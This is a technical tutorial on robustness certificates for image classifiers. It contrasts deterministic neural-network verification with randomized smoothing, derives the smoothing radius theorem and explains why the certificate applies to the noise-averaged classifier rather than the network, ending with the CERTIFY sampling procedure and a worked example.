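# What randomized smoothing certificates certify, compared with deterministic verification

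## Background: two ways to certify a prediction against small changes

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close enough to a given one. Deterministic verification proves this guarantee for a neural network itself. Randomized smoothing uses the network to build a second classifier, which takes a majority vote over the network's answers on noisy copies of the input. The guarantee then applies to this second classifier, with a small stated chance of error.

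A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier scores each class and returns the one with the highest score. In 2013 and 2014, two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, showed that an attacker can change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. These perturbations rarely arise by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, but a deliberate search finds them with little computation. Many defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against later, stronger ones. A certificate is meant to end this cycle because it covers every perturbation up to a given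 size, including any that future attacks might find.

### What a certificate claims

The size of a change is commonly measured by its $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single pixel value. All inputs within distance $r$ of $x$ form a ball, which is round under the $\ell_2$ norm and a cube under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

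Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel value by the full 255 grey levels, 100 values by 25 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels. On large images, the size of a perturbation depends heavily on the norm, so a radius means little unless the norm is given. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by 8 levels is a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255 but $\ell_2$ size about 12. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 contains an $\ell_\infty$ cube of radius only $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, which is less than one grey level.

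With a norm fixed, every certificate of this kind makes one claim:

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r:\quad f(x') = f(x).$$

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius on every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that certificates are oversold as security, point out that an image an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for the wrong class. The usual metric, certified accuracy at radius $r$, therefore measures correctness and robustness together. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and on which it is proven robust within $r$. The share on which it is actually both correct and robust may be higher, because some robust predictions go unproved.

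A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Soundness alone is easy, because a method that declines every request has it. A method is complete if it always settles the matter, by proving the claim when it is true and refuting it when it is false. (The vocabulary wobbles between papers. Cohen and colleagues use "exact" to mean complete, while Cullen and colleagues use it for any method that involves no sampling.)

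In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) frame the problem as finding the smallest lead that the predicted class has over any rival anywhere in the ball. If that lead is positive, the prediction cannot change within the ball. A method is complete if it computes this minimum exactly. A method that computes only a lower bound is sound, but it may fail to certify a robust prediction.

### Verdicts without sampling

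A network small enough to work by hand shows what the deterministic methods do. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

These networks usually get their nonlinearity from the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the scores of classes A and B. At $x = (1,\ 0.5)$, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network returns A with a lead of 1.

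Suppose each input may change by up to 0.2, so the allowed inputs form an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $x_2$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A's score, $x_1+x_2$, is therefore at least 1.1, and B's score, $x_1-x_2$, is at most 0.9. This proves with a few additions that A wins for all of the infinitely many inputs in the ball. The technique is interval bound propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation. In a real network, the program computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, which takes computation of the same order as running the network.

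At a radius of 0.3 the same calculation gives A at least 0.9 and B at most 1.1, so it can't show that A wins. A's worst case needs $x_1 = 0.7$ and B's best case needs $x_1 = 1.3$, so the two can't occur together, but interval bounds don't track how each unit depends on the inputs. Linear relaxation does, by bounding each unit with a linear expression in the inputs. Here $x_1+x_2$ stays positive, so $h_1$ equals it. The quantity inside $h_2$ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and over that range the ReLU lies on or below the straight line joining its two endpoints, so $h_2 \le \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1)$. Subtracting this bound from $h_1$ leaves an expression whose smallest value on the ball is 0.35, so A still wins everywhere on the ball. Verifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly use linear relaxation.

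At a radius of 0.45, the straight line is also too loose to prove the claim, since it gives a lower bound of −0.1 on A's lead. The remaining option is to split into cases. If $h_2$ is on, the lead is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. If $h_2$ is off, B's score is zero and A's is at least 0.6. The lead is positive in both cases, so the claim holds. It fails at a radius of 0.6, where the input (1, −0.1) scores 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B.

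| Radius | Lead by intervals | Lead by linear relaxation | True smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | −1.40 | −0.55 | −0.20 |

Every bound in the middle columns is at or below the truth, which is soundness. The negative entries beside a positive truth are incompleteness.

Exact search works by splitting the problem into cases. Some tools give the whole network to a general-purpose solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat each ReLU as a logical alternative, on or off, and mixed-integer programming encodes the same alternative as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Branch and bound scales better because it first computes quick bounds like those above and splits a unit only where they fail. All of these methods are complete, and all can take exponential time in the worst case, since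 $n$ undecided units allow up to $2^n$ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm to avoid exponential time on every network. Li and colleagues estimated that, as of 2022, the best tools could in practice handle about 100,000 units when the network had been trained to be easy to verify and about 10,000 otherwise.

A complete verifier is also only guaranteed to reach an answer if it has unlimited time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, describes the field's annual competition, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and also uses mixed-integer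 programming on smaller networks. A counterexample is easier to check than a verdict that the property holds, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. A "holds" verdict is only reliable if the tool is correct, including in how it handles rounding errors.

The third deterministic route avoids search by building the guarantee into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. If $L$ is small and the top score has a large lead, the input must move some distance before another score can catch up. Brau and colleagues give the radius for the $\ell_2$ norm as the lead divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$, and computing it takes one ordinary run of the network. For the toy network $L = \sqrt{2}$ and the lead is 1, so the certified radius is 0.5. Here the radius equals the distance to the nearest tie, at (1, 0).

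The toy example makes this method look better than it usually is, because its weight matrix is orthogonal up to a scale factor and so stretches every direction equally. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. Multiplying the layers' constants together is easier, but for a network trained in the ordinary way it usually gives an $L$ that is far too large, and so a tiny radius. Designers therefore constrain each layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large leads under that constraint. This changes the function the network computes, but the certificate still applies to the network that is actually run.

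### Why smoothing arose

In 2019, deterministic verification did not work at the scale of ImageNet, the standard benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Exact methods stopped at around 100,000 activations. Relaxed methods went further, but Cohen and colleagues could find none that was feasible on a network expressive enough for ImageNet, and most depended on particular architectures. The gap has since narrowed, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports deterministic ImageNet certificates for Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters. Randomized smoothing got around the 2019 limits by certifying a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

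Take the base network $f$ and an input $x$. Make many copies of $x$, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, and let $f$ classify them all. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothed classifier is stable because the clouds of noisy copies around nearby inputs overlap. If the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is not large compared with $\sigma$, their clouds share much of their mass, which limits how much the vote shares can change. A class with a big enough majority at $x$ therefore keeps it at $x'$, and the certified radius grows with that majority and with $\sigma$. This holds for any $f$, regardless of the network's size or architecture.

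The base classifier $f$ must be able to recognize very noisy images. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a typical noise vector on a 224 by 224 colour image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 194, while the radii that Cohen and colleagues tabulate for ImageNet run from 0.5 to 3. Ordinary training doesn't include such noisy images, so they trained their network on them.

The idea was about a year old by then. Mathias Lecuyer and co-workers had proved a first guarantee under the name PixelDP, using inequalities from differential privacy (a theory of how little one person's data can affect a published result). They had also used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. Bai Li and co-workers obtained larger radii with tools from information theory. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest $\ell_2$ radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone, and most later work starts from their version.

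### What a count of votes can prove

Nobody can compute those vote shares exactly when $f$ is a large network, so a program has to estimate them by sampling. The number of sampled votes for a given class follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated flips of a biased coin.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias comes up heads 100 times in 100 tosses. It would be rash to conclude that it always does. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time produces such a run with probability $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%, which is unlikely but hardly unheard of. A coin at 93% does it less than once in a thousand attempts. So fix a tolerance for error, $\alpha = 0.001$, and rule out every bias under which a run this good would have a probability below $\alpha$. For $n$ heads in $n$ tosses, what survives is

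$$p \ \ge\ \alpha^{1/n},$$

or about 0.933 for 100 tosses, 0.9931 for 1,000 and 0.99993 for 100,000. The bound creeps towards 1 and never arrives, even if the coin has heads on both sides. With some tails in the record the same reasoning applies to the probability of at least as many heads as came up, and 90 heads in 100 tosses support a bound of roughly 0.775. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound.

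The 0.001 is the procedure's maximum error rate. Whatever the coin's true bias, someone who repeats the whole experiment many times will announce a false bound at most one time in a thousand. They can't tell from the tosses in any one experiment whether its bound is false.

In smoothing, each toss is one noisy copy of the input, and heads means that $f$ returned the leading class. A smoothing certificate therefore differs from the proofs about the toy network in two ways. First, it applies to $g$ rather than $f$, so the base network may well change its answer somewhere inside the certified ball. Second, the program only estimates $g$'s votes, so the certificate may be false, with probability at most $\alpha$. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, covers both kinds of certificate with one definition, under which a certified claim holds either always or with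 probability at least $1-\alpha$. In an earlier survey, though, Li and colleagues benchmarked the two families separately because their certificates differ in meaning and apply to different kinds of model.

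## The radius is a property of the noise-averaged classifier, not of the network

A smoothing certificate turns two probabilities into a distance. Let A be the class that the smoothed classifier $g$ returns at $x$, let $p_A$ be the probability that the base network $f$ returns A on a noisy copy $x+\varepsilon$, and let $p_B$ be the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns A at every point closer to $x$, in the $\ell_2$ norm, than

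$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.841)\approx 1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)\approx 2$. With only two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so a 97.7% majority gives a radius of about two standard deviations of the noise.

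With more than two classes, A can have a positive radius without a majority of the votes, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) stress in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. If A has 40% of the votes, no other class has more than 10%, and $\sigma=0.5$, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.26, while the two-class formula gives no positive radius.

The theorem assumes nothing else about $f$, whose outputs can even be random. It also holds when a lower bound estimated from samples replaces $p_A$.

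### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

For two classes, the proof finds how small A's vote share could be at $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a fixed perturbation of length $r$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud shifted by $\delta$. All we know about $f$ is that the region where it returns A contains a fraction $p_A$ of the cloud around $x$. A's smallest possible vote share at $x+\delta$ therefore comes from whichever such region contains the least of the cloud around $x+\delta$.

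The worst-case region has probability $p_A$ under noise centred at $x$ and as little probability as possible under noise centred at $x+\delta$. We can build it by adding small patches of space in order of the ratio of their probability at $x+\delta$ to their probability at $x$, lowest first, until their total probability at $x$ reaches $p_A$. Any other region with the same total at $x$ must replace some of these patches with ones that have higher ratios, which raises its probability at $x+\delta$. This argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

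For two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, the cost ratio at a point $z$ is

$$\frac{\text{density at } z \text{ of the cloud around } x+\delta}{\text{density at } z \text{ of the cloud around } x} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^{\top} z}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}\Big).$$

The ratio rises steadily in the direction of $\delta$ and is constant in directions perpendicular to it. Taking the patches with the lowest ratio first therefore fills a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$, so the worst possible $f$ is a linear classifier.

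It remains to find the wall. A half-space that holds a fraction $p_A$ of the cloud around $x$ ends at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The point $x+\delta$ is closer to the wall by $r$, so A's share there is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This is the lowest share that A can have at distance $r$ for any $f$. It is above one half exactly when $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the theorem. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.977$, A gets at least 84% of the votes at distance 0.5 and at least 50% at distance 1, so the certified radius is 1.

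With several classes, the same argument gives two bounds. At distance $r$, A's share is at least the expression above and every other class's share is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$, and these bounds are equal at $r=R$.

Cohen and colleagues' second theorem shows that nobody can improve the radius without learning more about $f$. Take any perturbation $\delta$ longer than $R$. The half-space classifier built for that $\delta$ has exactly the observed vote shares at $x$, and its smoothed version no longer returns A at $x+\delta$. Someone who knows only the vote shares can't exclude that this classifier is the real $f$. The points for which the vote shares alone guarantee class A therefore fill the ball of radius $R$ and extend no further. (The theorem assumes $p_A+p_B\le 1$, which costs nothing, since a bound on $p_B$ above $1-p_A$ can always come down to $1-p_A$.)

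However, this describes the worst $f$, which depends on $\delta$. A given network may behave much better than the half-space in every direction.

### The same bound as a Lipschitz constant

The theorem has a second proof, which makes smoothing look more like the deterministic Lipschitz method. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the vote share of one class as a function of the input. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that for any $f$ at all,

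$$x \mapsto \Phi^{-1}\big(\hat p(x)\big) \quad\text{has Lipschitz constant } \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Moving the input by $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ each. Another class can therefore tie with the top class only once $2r/\sigma$ reaches the original gap between these two values, which happens at $r = R$ or later.

Transforming the vote share by $\Phi^{-1}$ gives a larger certified radius. Salman and colleagues also bound the untransformed vote share, which for $\sigma=1$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. This simpler bound cannot certify a radius above about 0.63, even for a unanimous vote, whereas the radius from the transformed version has no upper limit. When two classes nearly tie at one half each, the simpler bound gives about half the radius of the transformed one.

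A deterministic Lipschitz certificate divides the network's lead by a constant that a designer had to build into the layers. Under smoothing, the constant $1/\sigma$ comes from the noise alone and, as Brau and colleagues note, requires no regularity of the base model. This is a large practical advantage, but it also means the constant gives no information about the base model. The constant applies to the vote shares of $g$. The base model $f$, which casts the votes, jumps from one class to another at its decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

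### Nothing follows for the network

For example, let $\sigma=1$, and let $f$ be a one-dimensional classifier that returns A everywhere except on the interval from 0.01 to 0.06, where it returns B. At $x=0$, the chance that a noisy copy lands in the interval is about 0.020, so $p_A$ is about 0.980 and the theorem certifies $g$ to a distance of just over 2.05. The network $f$ itself switches to B at 0.01, so the certified radius is about 200 times the distance to the network's nearest adversarial example. The certificate is still correct because it applies to $g$, which returns A throughout that radius.

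At an input of 0.03, inside the interval, the network returns B, and a deterministic verifier could prove that it keeps returning B up to a distance of 0.02. The smoothed classifier returns A, again with 98% of the votes.

| Input | $f$ returns | Distance at which $f$ changes | $g$ returns | Certified radius for $g$ (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.01 | A | 2.05 |
| 0.03 | B | 0.02 | A | 2.05 |
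| 0.5 | A | 0.44 | A | 2.09 |

In the middle row, two valid certificates give opposite classes for the same input. They are consistent because they apply to different functions. A person who certifies $g$ but then runs $f$, perhaps because one pass through the network takes less compute than thousands, has no guarantee.

A more careful theorem could not rule out cases like the narrow interval. Changing $f$ on a set that the noise hits with probability zero, such as a single point next to $x$, leaves every vote share unchanged. So no formula based only on the vote shares can guarantee a minimum distance from $x$ to the nearest error of $f$.

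In high dimensions the separation becomes much wider, because Gaussian noise almost never lands near its centre. The squared length of $\varepsilon$ is a sum of $d$ squares, each $\sigma^2$ on average, so the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At $\sigma=0.25$ the noise's length is about 13.9 and varies by only about 0.2 between draws. Cohen and colleagues certify radii below 1 at that noise level.

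The chance that such a noise vector is shorter than 1 is below $10^{-2800}$, so a program that certifies a radius of 0.75 has almost certainly never run the network on a point inside the certified ball. If $f$ were changed to return the wrong class everywhere within distance 1 of the image, the vote shares would change by less than $10^{-2800}$ and the certificate would still hold. Cohen and colleagues' intuition is that large random perturbations drown out small adversarial ones. The guarantee comes entirely from how $f$ behaves far from the image, on inputs that look like a photograph covered in static.

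The same calculation shows that a deterministic certificate for $f$ does not carry over to $g$. Suppose a complete verifier has proved that $f$ returns A throughout a ball of radius 1 around a CIFAR-10 image, and $f$ returns B everywhere else. Then practically every vote at the centre is for B, so $g$ returns B there with a very large certified radius. In this two-class setting, $g$ returns A at the centre only if the ball's radius exceeds about 13.9. The requirement is much milder in one dimension, where an interval only has to be wider than about 1.35 standard deviations of the noise.

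Smoothing also shrinks real decision regions, which are not balls. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, and also prove that smoothing leads to uneven accuracy across classes. They argue that training the network on noisy images doesn't necessarily fix these problems. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows the effect on a two-dimensional toy problem, where the losing class's region shrinks as $\sigma$ grows and hardly any boundary is left at $\sigma=4$. The classifier is then extremely stable and its certificates are valid, but it has stopped recognizing one of its classes. A user therefore can't assume that $g$ has the same accuracy on each class as $f$.

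Salman and colleagues report that standard adversarial training of the base network $f$ gives good robustness against known attacks, but that this robustness doesn't translate into equally good certificates for the smoothed classifier $g$. They trained some networks on adversarial images that fool $f$, with and without added noise, and others on images that fool a smoothed version of $f$. The second approach gave better certified accuracy overall. Their best ImageNet classifier reached 56% at a radius of 0.5, against 49% for Cohen and colleagues' network. Both were certified with the same sampling procedure, so the difference came only from a better-suited $f$.

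Training for smoothing also tends to make the network itself smoother. Delattre and colleagues estimated how steeply a 110-layer network's scores change near test images. The estimate was 235 when the network was trained without noise, 25 with noise at $\sigma=0.25$, and 3.8 at $\sigma=1$. These estimates come from a search for steep spots, which can miss the steepest one, and they don't guarantee anything about any particular input.

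### Linear classifiers: the one case where both radii agree

For a linear classifier with two classes, the distinction between $f$ and $g$ disappears. Let $f(x)=\operatorname{sign}(w^{\top}x+b)$, and let $m = |w^{\top}x+b|/\|w\|_2$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary. The noise affects the score only through $w^{\top}\varepsilon$, a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The probability that a noisy copy stays on the same side as $x$ is therefore

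$$p_A = \Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big).$$

$p_A$ is above one half at every point off the boundary, so $g$ returns the same class as $f$ everywhere. Putting $p_A$ into the two-class formula gives $R=\sigma\cdot m/\sigma = m$, the true distance to the boundary. The bound is exact here because a half-space is the worst case in the proof.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ does not depend on the noise level $\sigma$. At a point 0.5 from the decision boundary, $\sigma=0.25$ gives $p_A=0.977$ and $\sigma=1$ gives $p_A=0.691$, but $R=0.5$ in both cases because increasing $\sigma$ reduces $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by the same factor. For other networks, a larger $\sigma$ can increase the radius, but only by changing the smoothed classifier $g$.

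The two-input network in the background comes close to this case. Near its input $(1,\ 0.5)$, the boundary between A and B is the straight line $x_2=0$. The only other feature of its decision regions is a zone where both scores are zero, which is more than four standard deviations away at $\sigma=0.25$. The smoothing radius is 0.500, the same as the deterministic Lipschitz radius. But we can tell that the network is close to this case only because we know where its boundaries are. A network that misclassifies a point very close to the input could have the same 97.7% vote share.

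Cohen and colleagues state the result only for two classes. With three or more, a linear classifier's regions meet at corners. Near a corner, noise pushes an input into the neighbouring regions with unequal probability, so $f$ and $g$ generally differ again.

### How far the radius can fall short of the truth about $g$

The certificate gives no guarantee about $f$. Its radius is exact for the worst $g$, but it can be much smaller than the true radius of the actual $g$. In the interval example, B gets at most about 2% of the votes at any input, so $g$ returns A on the whole line. The true radius of $g$ is therefore infinite, while the certified radius is 2.05.

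Cohen and colleagues give a construction in which the shortfall is as bad as it can be. Let $\sigma=1$, and let $f$ return B on the interval from −0.668 to 0.668 and A everywhere else. At $x=0$ the interval catches 49.6% of the noisy copies, so A wins with 50.4%, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.01. But an interval of fixed width catches the most votes when the noise centres on it. At every other input B does worse, and $g$ returns A everywhere. By widening the interval slightly, one can push the certified radius as close to zero as one likes while $g$ stays constant. (At $x=0$ the network itself returns B and keeps doing so up to a distance of 0.668, so a deterministic certificate for $f$ would be larger than the smoothing certificate for $g$, and for the opposite class.)

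The shortfall arises because a half-space whose boundary lies 0.01 from the input would also produce a vote share of 50.4%, and the formula has to hold in that case too. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the general point that the bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the perturbation size, so any two functions with the same smoothed value at $x$ get the same bound. Such a certificate is called black-box because it relies only on the network's outputs, without using its inner workings.

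In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) measure how much this weakens the certificate by comparing two numbers for a ball around $x$. The perfect certificate is the lowest vote share that the winning class has anywhere in the ball, given full knowledge of $f$. The noise-based certificate is the lowest share it could have there under any classifier that produces the same votes at $x$. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball and a cone-shaped decision boundary, the gap between the two widens as the cone becomes sharper, and for the sharpest cones it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Since vote shares run from 0 to 1, the noise-based certificate can fall to zero on a problem where the true share is close to 1.

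Sharp cones are an extreme case that trained networks may not contain, so Ettedgui and colleagues looked for signs of looseness in three CIFAR-10 networks. If the half-space worst case holds, increasing the noise must lower the winning class's share. When they increased the radius of the uniform noise by 0.05, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The certificate for those images is provably below the best possible. The test measures how often this happens but not how much radius is lost, and it uses uniform rather than Gaussian noise. I.i.d. Gaussian smoothing has separate dimension-related limits for $\ell_\infty$ balls, which belong with the measured comparisons.

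Since ignorance about $f$ causes the looseness, knowing more about $f$ should reduce it. Researchers have studied three kinds of additional information, and each has a drawback.

The slope of the vote share is the most obvious candidate. At the centre of the interval from −0.668 to 0.668, A's share is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. A half-space always has the steepest slope that its vote share permits, so a zero slope rules it out. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the best radius provable from the vote share and the size of its gradient together. The worst case becomes a slab, with A between two parallel walls and the other class on both sides. This is still a bad case, because a zero slope forces the opposing votes to split evenly between two sides but not to spread out in all directions. In the interval construction,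 the formula raises the certificate from 0.01 to about 0.14, although the true radius is infinite. In the earlier example at $x=0$, it raises the certificate from 2.05 to about 2.3.

Levine and colleagues call the small gain "a fundamental negative result" because their bound is also tight. The number of samples needed to estimate the gradient also grows in proportion to the number of input values, and their illustration uses a hundred million samples on images of 49 pixels. They devised a variant that needs fewer samples, but it improved certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only marginally.

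Ettedgui and colleagues propose querying the network under several noise distributions at once. The smoothed classifier keeps its original noise, so its accuracy doesn't suffer, and the extra distributions are used only to gather information about $f$ during certification. They prove that with enough distributions, the certificate gets arbitrarily close to the perfect one. The proof covers the neighbourhood with a grid of small cells and measures $f$ on each, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge of the boundary's shape can reduce that number drastically. Without it, the procedure amounts to mapping the network by brute force, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

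A Lipschitz constant for the base network can also give a larger certified radius. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) explains that the worst case for smoothing is a half-space classifier, which jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary. A function whose slope is at most $L$ needs a distance of at least $1/L$ to rise that far, so its smoothed version changes more gradually than the worst case and has a larger radius. This only works if smoothing averages the network's scores instead of counting its votes, because a vote always jumps between 0 and 1. The larger radius therefore belongs to the score-averaging classifier, which is different from both the base network and the vote-counting classifier.

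Delattre and colleagues calculate the resulting radii, which increase most when the vote is close. The gain shrinks as the winning share approaches 1 or the noise level rises. On CIFAR-10, accuracy computed from the adjusted radii was closer to accuracy measured under attack, which suggests that smoothness of the base network explains part of the gap between certified and observed robustness. But the calculation used estimated local constants, and they present the results as an approximation that explains the gap, not as certificates.

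A valid certificate needs a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the 110-layer network trained at $\sigma=0.25$, multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of about $3\times10^{12}$, which is useless when the estimated constant is 25. For LiResNet, an architecture designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the same product is 9 and the estimate is 7.9. The bound is usable because of that design, but a network designed this way can already have its own deterministic certificate.

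## How the radius is estimated from samples, and with what failure probability

Cohen and colleagues estimate the radius by replacing the exact vote share $p_A$ in the formula with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound computed from sampled votes.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Their procedure, CERTIFY, takes a network $f$, a noise level $\sigma$, an input $x$, two sample sizes $n_0$ and $n$, and a failure probability $\alpha$. It has four steps:

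1. Draw $n_0$ noisy copies of $x$, run $f$ on each, and take the class with the most votes as a guess $\hat c$ at what $g$ returns.
2. Draw $n$ new noisy copies and count the number $k$ on which $f$ returns $\hat c$.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true share of $\hat c$.
4. If $\underline{p} > \tfrac12$, return the class $\hat c$ and the radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

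The bound in step 3 is the one from the coin example, written for $k$ votes out of $n$:

$$\underline{p} = \inf\{\,p : \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \ge k) > \alpha\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of votes, out of $n$, for a class with true share $p$. Standard statistical software computes it directly. The library function that Cohen and colleagues call returns a two-sided interval, so they pass it $2\alpha$ and keep only the lower end.

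Step 4 uses the two-class formula even when there are a thousand classes. It sets $p_B = 1-\underline{p}$, which treats all the votes that didn't go to $\hat c$ as votes for a single rival. Cohen and colleagues chose this because they found that the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up.

In most of their experiments $n_0 = 100$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a 2018 graphics card. (Ordinary predictions use a separate procedure that needs far fewer votes.)

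### The guarantee and its proof

Proposition 2 in the same paper gives the guarantee. For any $f$ and $x$,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\text{CERTIFY returns } (\hat c, R) \text{ and } g(x+\delta) \ne \hat c \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_2 < R\Big) \le \alpha.$$

The probability is over the noise that the program draws, and a run that abstains counts as a success.

The proof starts with the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose a class has true share $p$, and let $k^*$ be the smallest count with $\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\ge k^*) \le \alpha$. The bound can exceed $p$ only if the class gets at least $k^*$ of the $n$ votes, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ by the definition of $k^*$.

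The votes in step 2 are independent of those in step 1, so for any guess $\hat c$, $k$ is binomial with success probability equal to the true share of $\hat c$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, that share is at least $\underline{p}$. When this bound holds and the program doesn't abstain, $\underline{p}$ is above one half and every other class has a share of at most $1-\underline{p}$. The radius theorem with $p_A=\underline{p}$ and $p_B=1-\underline{p}$ then gives the radius that CERTIFY returns, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$.

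A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. If $\hat c$ isn't the most common class, its true share is at most one half, so the program abstains unless the bound fails. This is why 100 votes are enough for the guess. With two classes at 55% and 45%, about 13% of runs would guess the wrong class, and nearly all of those would end in abstention. When the top class has a 99% share, a wrong guess almost never happens.

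### Why the guess needs its own votes

The procedure picks the leading class from the first 100 votes and estimates that class's share from the main sample. Using the main sample for both would tend to overstate the share, because the class that leads a sample tends to be overrepresented in it by chance.

Suppose $f$ gives each of ten classes 10% of the votes, and a program draws 100 votes with $\alpha = 0.001$. For a class chosen in advance, the lower bound exceeds the true share of 10% only if that class gets at least 21 votes, which has a probability of about 0.08%. If the program instead computes the bound for the class with the most votes in this sample, the bound is wrong whenever any of the ten classes gets at least 21 votes. This has a probability of about 0.8%, roughly eight times the allowed failure probability $\alpha$.

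Reusing the votes would do less damage in CERTIFY, because a certificate needs a bound above one half and at most two classes can have shares close to that. When two classes are almost tied, either could come out ahead by chance, so reuse would roughly double the rate of false certificates. The guarantee would still need a correction for this, and drawing 100 extra votes on top of 100,000 is easier than working one out.

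### A worked example

Take $\sigma = 0.25$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, and suppose 99,000 of the votes go to A. A class with a true share of 0.98899 would get 99,000 votes or more with a probability of 0.001, so this is the lower bound. Its value under $\Phi^{-1}$ is 2.290, and the radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.290 \approx 0.572.$$

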